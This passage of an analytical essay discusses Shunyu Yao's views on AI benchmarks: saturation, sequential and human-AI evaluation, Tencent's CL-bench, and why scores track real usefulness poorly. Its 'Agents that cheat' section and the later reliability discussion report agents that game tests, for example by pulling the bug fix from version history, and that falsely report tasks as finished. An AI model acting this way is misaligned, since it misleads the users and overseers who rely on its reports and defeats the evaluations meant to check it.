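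In the interview that Sinica published, Yao was more specific about data than he had been in the essay. He said that even a team that wants only a coding agent needs much more than coding data, because the agent also has to converse, search, follow instructions and reason. He believes in transfer, and said that the chat and search skills his team had developed with Yuanbao could carry over to Tencent's other products. But this is a smaller claim than a 30% gain on a task that nobody had targeted, because it concerns transfer between related skills after a company has gathered many kinds of data.

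He also does not think the method is finished. In January, according to ChinaTalk, he complained that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems such as pre-training, which others have already shown to be solvable. He thought too few would risk working on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. In June he called it "uninspiring" that everyone was copying one line of development. He thought much remained to be done in robotics and in models that handle images and sound. He also said Tencent should put resources into exploratory work, including the search for the next paradigm, even though the results were uncertain.

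## Benchmark saturation and the value of evaluation research

Yao's argument about benchmarks holds even if the recipe has limits, as long as the recipe works on the kind of test researchers usually write. *The Second Half* says that harder tests of that kind are solved "increasingly soon". Yao's evidence is Jason Wei's chart, and he adds no scores of his own. His one example is an evaluation based on human exams, which he says was a bold idea in 2021 and was saturated three years later. He wants researchers to question two assumptions rather than write a harder exam.

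### Working alone and starting afresh

Most tests run automatically, with the agent working alone. Yao objects that nobody sends customer service one very long message, waits ten minutes and expects the reply to settle everything. He names Chatbot Arena, which uses real people, and his own tau-bench as benchmarks that already allow some back and forth.

Yao also objects to the i.i.d. assumption. He writes that a Google engineer gets better at fixing problems in the company's code as she gets to know it, while a coding agent solves many problems in the same code without gaining familiarity. Methods for giving agents long-term memory exist, but he complains that academia has no proper benchmark to show why anyone needs them.

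Suppose a test has 500 tasks from one code repository. Agent A solves 60% of tasks throughout the test. Agent B starts at 50%, but it learns the code as it goes, and its success rate rises by ten percentage points after every 100 tasks.

| Tasks | A solves | B solves, memory reset | B solves, memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 101–200 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 201–300 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
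| 301–400 | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| 401–500 | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| Whole test | 300 (60%) | 250 (50%) | 350 (70%) |

With the same two agents, B loses to A by ten points if researchers reset B's memory before each task, as the usual test does, but wins by ten if they run the tasks in order and let B remember.

Sequential tests have drawbacks that Yao does not discuss. Agent B is still behind after 200 tasks and catches up only at 300, so a shorter test would favor the wrong agent. Researchers would also have to run the whole sequence several times in different orders, because a rising score might only mean that the easy tasks came last. Independent tasks don't need these repeated runs and can run in parallel, so researchers have practical reasons to prefer them, beyond habit.

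At least one coding benchmark now works partly this way. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* divides 36 programming problems into 196 successive checkpoints. Under its strict scoring, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves 16.3% of the checkpoints and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solves 14.3%. Under "iso" scoring, which appears to judge each checkpoint in isolation, Sol leads by 32.1% to 31.6%. That lead is a single checkpoint, so the change in ranking may be due to chance. But both models' scores are about half as high under strict scoring, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

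### How quickly tests wear out

One reader in the Hacker News thread *The Second Half* argued that benchmark saturation will keep happening and is a good thing, because there is room for new and more diverse tests. The reader thought it highly likely that at least one of these tests would eventually cover everything Yao asked for. The reader and Yao therefore disagree less about what tests should look like than about whether researchers will develop them without being urged to.

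Yao was right about how quickly models would saturate benchmarks. The clearest case is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd writes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that he had predicted models would score 32% on it by the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most. They reached 94% by September. Scores can't rise much further, since answer keys contain mistakes and most tests saturate at 90–95%, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 12* of his course on post-training.

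Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls benchmarks obsolete if they consist of text-only questions that are easy to grade and take human experts several hours at most. Its example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that remained challenging for a remarkably long time but is now clearly saturated.

The Hacker News reader was right too, because new tests with low scores keep appearing. Snorkel AI lists best scores of 15.8% on MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, and 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which tests code changes that span several files. But low first scores do not stay low for long. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos got 80% on one test of whether models can keep track of long inputs, where earlier scores were below 40%.

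The article advises benchmark designers to give up at least one feature of the old format by adding pictures, lengthening the tasks, accepting answers that are hard to grade, or setting problems that no human expert can solve. Yao would call some of this inertia, since an unsolved mathematics problem is still an exam question. But the article also proposes testing models on a series of games instead of a single one, because people get good at a game by playing it repeatedly. It describes the evidence that AI can improve this way as negative so far, but patchy. The proposal reflects Yao's objection to the i.i.d. assumption, although the article does not mention him.

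The article also gives a good reason to keep some narrow tests. When an agent fails at a realistic job, the failure alone doesn't show whether it reasoned badly or went wrong somewhere else.

### Testing people and AI together

None of Epoch AI's four changes involves a person working alongside the model. Other researchers, who don't mention Yao, have argued for this kind of evaluation in more detail than he did. Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and a model solve a task together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* expresses the result as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget, L is minutes of human time and Y is how well the pair performs. Setting L to zero gives the model's solo score, and setting K to zero gives the person's. Researchers can then work out how much each extra minute of human attention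 adds. Two models with the same solo score could look very different if one needs an hour of supervision and the other needs five minutes.

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) supports Yao's worry by citing earlier research which found that improving a model's accuracy on its own can make a person and the model perform worse together, because people struggle to predict what a complex model will do. The paper suggests a first experiment that uses real GitHub issues to compare four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two together in real time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would measure how many issues were solved, whether people knew when to overrule the AI, and whether they had become better or worse at working without it.

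Their motive differs from Yao's. They fear that scoring AI against people steers the field towards replacing workers. Yao wants useful products, and nothing in his essay suggests he would object to products that replace workers.

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and results vary with who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use solo tests for screening, simulated people for quick trials, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They warn that simulated people probably show too little fatigue, bias and variety, and tau-bench's simulated user may have the same weakness. The Stanford project's page lists its centaur evaluations as in preparation.

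Since Yao wrote "The Second Half", including a person in the test has also become less important for some kinds of work. A developer who gives an agent a day's programming and comes back when it has finished uses it much as an automatic test does. Customer service still involves the back-and-forth between agent and customer that he described.

### Whether benchmarking is serious work

Yao expects the people who define tasks to become more important. An anonymous trainer of large models at Carnegie Mellon University, a friend of Koutian Wu, sees little sign of this. Wu published their private exchange in July 2026 in *The Value of Benchmarks, Market Mispricing, and the Ability to Frame Questions*, where neither of them mentions Yao. The friend says the mainstream view in industry is that "benchmarking isn't serious work". He says even students on campus can do it, and that companies care about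 pre-training first and post-training second. He also suspects some start-ups of crowdsourcing a benchmark paper to impress investors.

This is one person's impression from a joking chat, in which he also says that no company wants to hire him. But Wu concedes much of it. Wu writes that many benchmarks reformat existing questions, run a few models and publish a ranking. Making a model fail is easy, since anyone can hide the answer or ask about something obscure. Wu counts a benchmark as research only if it defines a real, stable capability that is hard to fake and researchers can learn something from a model's failures. The question behind it should point to a real constraint and be specific enough to turn into tasks and checks, and the results should change what people do next. Wu also asks who will still need the benchmark once interest in the paper fades.

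These conditions are stricter than Yao's. He asks mainly that a test resemble real work, but a realistic test can still leave researchers with no idea why a model failed.

Labs' spending is better evidence of their need for evaluation than their staff's comments about each other. According to Lambert, developers rely on benchmark scores to choose training data and to decide which version of a model to release, and labs work to improve their scores on about 50 prioritised tests. One thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000. The professionals who write tasks for GDPval, a test of office and other professional work, have 14 years of experience on average. Labs clearly need evaluation, whether or not they admire the people who do it. Wu likewise distinguishes between what a piece of work is worth and what the market pays for it.

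### Yao's own tests at Tencent

Tencent has given Yao the standing that Wu's friend says such work lacks. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reports in *坐在马化腾身旁的姚顺雨，拿到中国第一* (2026) that in September 2026 Tencent formally put him in charge of the department that builds its training data and evaluations, after he had run it for months.

Yao had explained his approach on stage in June. In 财联社's transcript *对谈实录* (2026), he says that people in China have a bad habit of 刷榜 (training models to climb leaderboards) and that practical value matters more. When Dowson Tong asked how internal tests differ from public rankings, Yao answered that benchmarks still have value but are very easy to overfit, meaning a developer can raise the score without making the model better at anything else. He wants tests that come from real products, where, he said, users ask vague questions and keep following up. Their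 requests show where a model falls below an acceptable minimum and can also suggest new benchmarks.

Tencent officially agrees with Yao, up to a point. Tencent (2026), announcing its Hy3 preview model, lists "authentic evaluation beyond standard benchmarks" among three principles it adopted in February. BestHub's *Tencent Hunyuan Launches Hy3 Preview*, a repost of the company's text, says this means tests Tencent builds itself, recent exams, human review and product trials. But a heading in the announcement says that the model "tops benchmarks", and the company's models still make headlines for their leaderboard rankings. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports that Hy4 tied for first among Chinese models on the SuperCLUE ranking in November.

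The most substantial product of this work is *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in February with Yao as last author. It tests whether a model can learn something new from material in its context and then use it. Experts invented legal systems and programming languages, altered real facts, or chose very obscure ones, so that a model could not rely on its pre-training. A model tested without the material solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. The benchmark has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Each context took experts about 20 hours, for a total of roughly 10,000 hours.

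Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%. Switching GPT-5.1 from low to high reasoning effort raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. The benchmark is close to what Yao had asked for in 2025, a test on which the recipe fails. The drop from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 also counts against his view that each new general model raises scores on every benchmark without anyone targeting them.

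The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and a model must satisfy all of them to solve the task. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 may therefore have learned more from the material than its score of 23.7% suggests.

CL-bench also only partly matches the setups Yao described. About half of its tasks depend on earlier ones, but nothing carries over from one context to the next, so a model cannot build up experience over months as the Google engineer does. Experts wrote the tasks in advance, so no person reacts to what the model does.

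Scores on CL-bench had hardly moved by the middle of 2026. Wizwand's *CL-Bench*, an aggregator page, lists top results of about 26%, and LLM Stats' *CL-bench* has MiniMax M3 at 20.5%. Both may lag behind the official leaderboard, and neither covers the strongest models of the autumn. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods on the benchmark and found limited gains over giving the model all the material.

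A companion test, CL-bench Life, uses group chats, scattered notes and activity records. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports an average score of 14.5% and a best score of 22.2%, by GPT-5.5. Tencent says it built both tests from its own business scenarios and that Hy3 preview made solid gains on them. Because Tencent is evaluating its own model on its own tests, they will need results from other developers to be very convincing.

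### Agents that cheat

A realistic test is of little use if an agent can pass it without doing the work, a problem the essay does not discuss. Lambert gives an example from SWE-bench, which Yao helped build. In 24% of its attempts, one open model searched the code's version history for the later change that had fixed the bug. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measured cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

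Cheating by agents makes Yao's programme harder to carry out. The standard defence is to remove everything the agent does not strictly need, such as web access or old versions of the code. Programmers have these at work, so removing them makes the test less like the job.

Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, studied more than 90,000 real agent sessions with 27 models. 字母榜 reports that agents wrongly reported that they had finished in about one session in ten, and that the figure was 48% in debugging. Tencent's Hy4 Preview came fifth in Arena's ranking, which is new and whose methods need checking. 字母榜 takes this placing as proof that Yao had bet on the right direction, but one good result can't prove that, and the model's false completion rate of 13.2% was worse than average.

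### What causes the utility problem

Few of Yao's first readers objected to his remark that AI had barely changed the economy. Judged by revenue, the claim no longer holds up well. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July. That is still less than 0.1% of world output. Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than what they gain.

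The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Yao's remark may still hold for GDP, but it no longer holds for the software business, and perhaps no longer for some young people looking for their first job.

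These figures also don't show whether poor test design caused the gap. Revenue grew while models were improving, but Lambert says that labs moved towards tests of real professional work in the same period, so either change could have helped revenue grow.

Reliability explains more of the gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness than Yao allows, though it is partly a testing problem. If one agent completes 85 of 100 jobs but reports them all as complete, and another completes 80 and reports its 20 failures, an ordinary benchmark ranks the first higher, even though its user has to check all 100 jobs to find the 15 bad ones. A better test would rank the second higher and give developers a reason to fix the problem. Some of the gap may also have been in the other direction. One Hacker News reader thought models did better in daily use than in tests because many everyday coding questions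 need little deep thought.

Slow adoption is harder to blame on tests. Brynjolfsson, who wants new evaluations, was also among the first to measure how organisational capital complements information technology. Roughly, he found that firms benefit from computers when they reorganise around them. Tong described something similar in June, saying that Tencent's engineers now do more design, testing starts earlier, and teams of three to five people build some of its AI products. A company that has not made such changes may get little from an excellent agent. 字母榜 adds that hardly any purchasing department would approve an agent that deletes files or falsely reports its progress.

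Writing independently of Yao, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, distinguish a system's immediate output from what happens later, when people act on it. They doubt that benchmarks could measure these later effects and argue that only methods such as field testing can. Yao's proposed setups would improve the measurement of output, but someone would still have to study a company to find out whether an agent had made it more productive.
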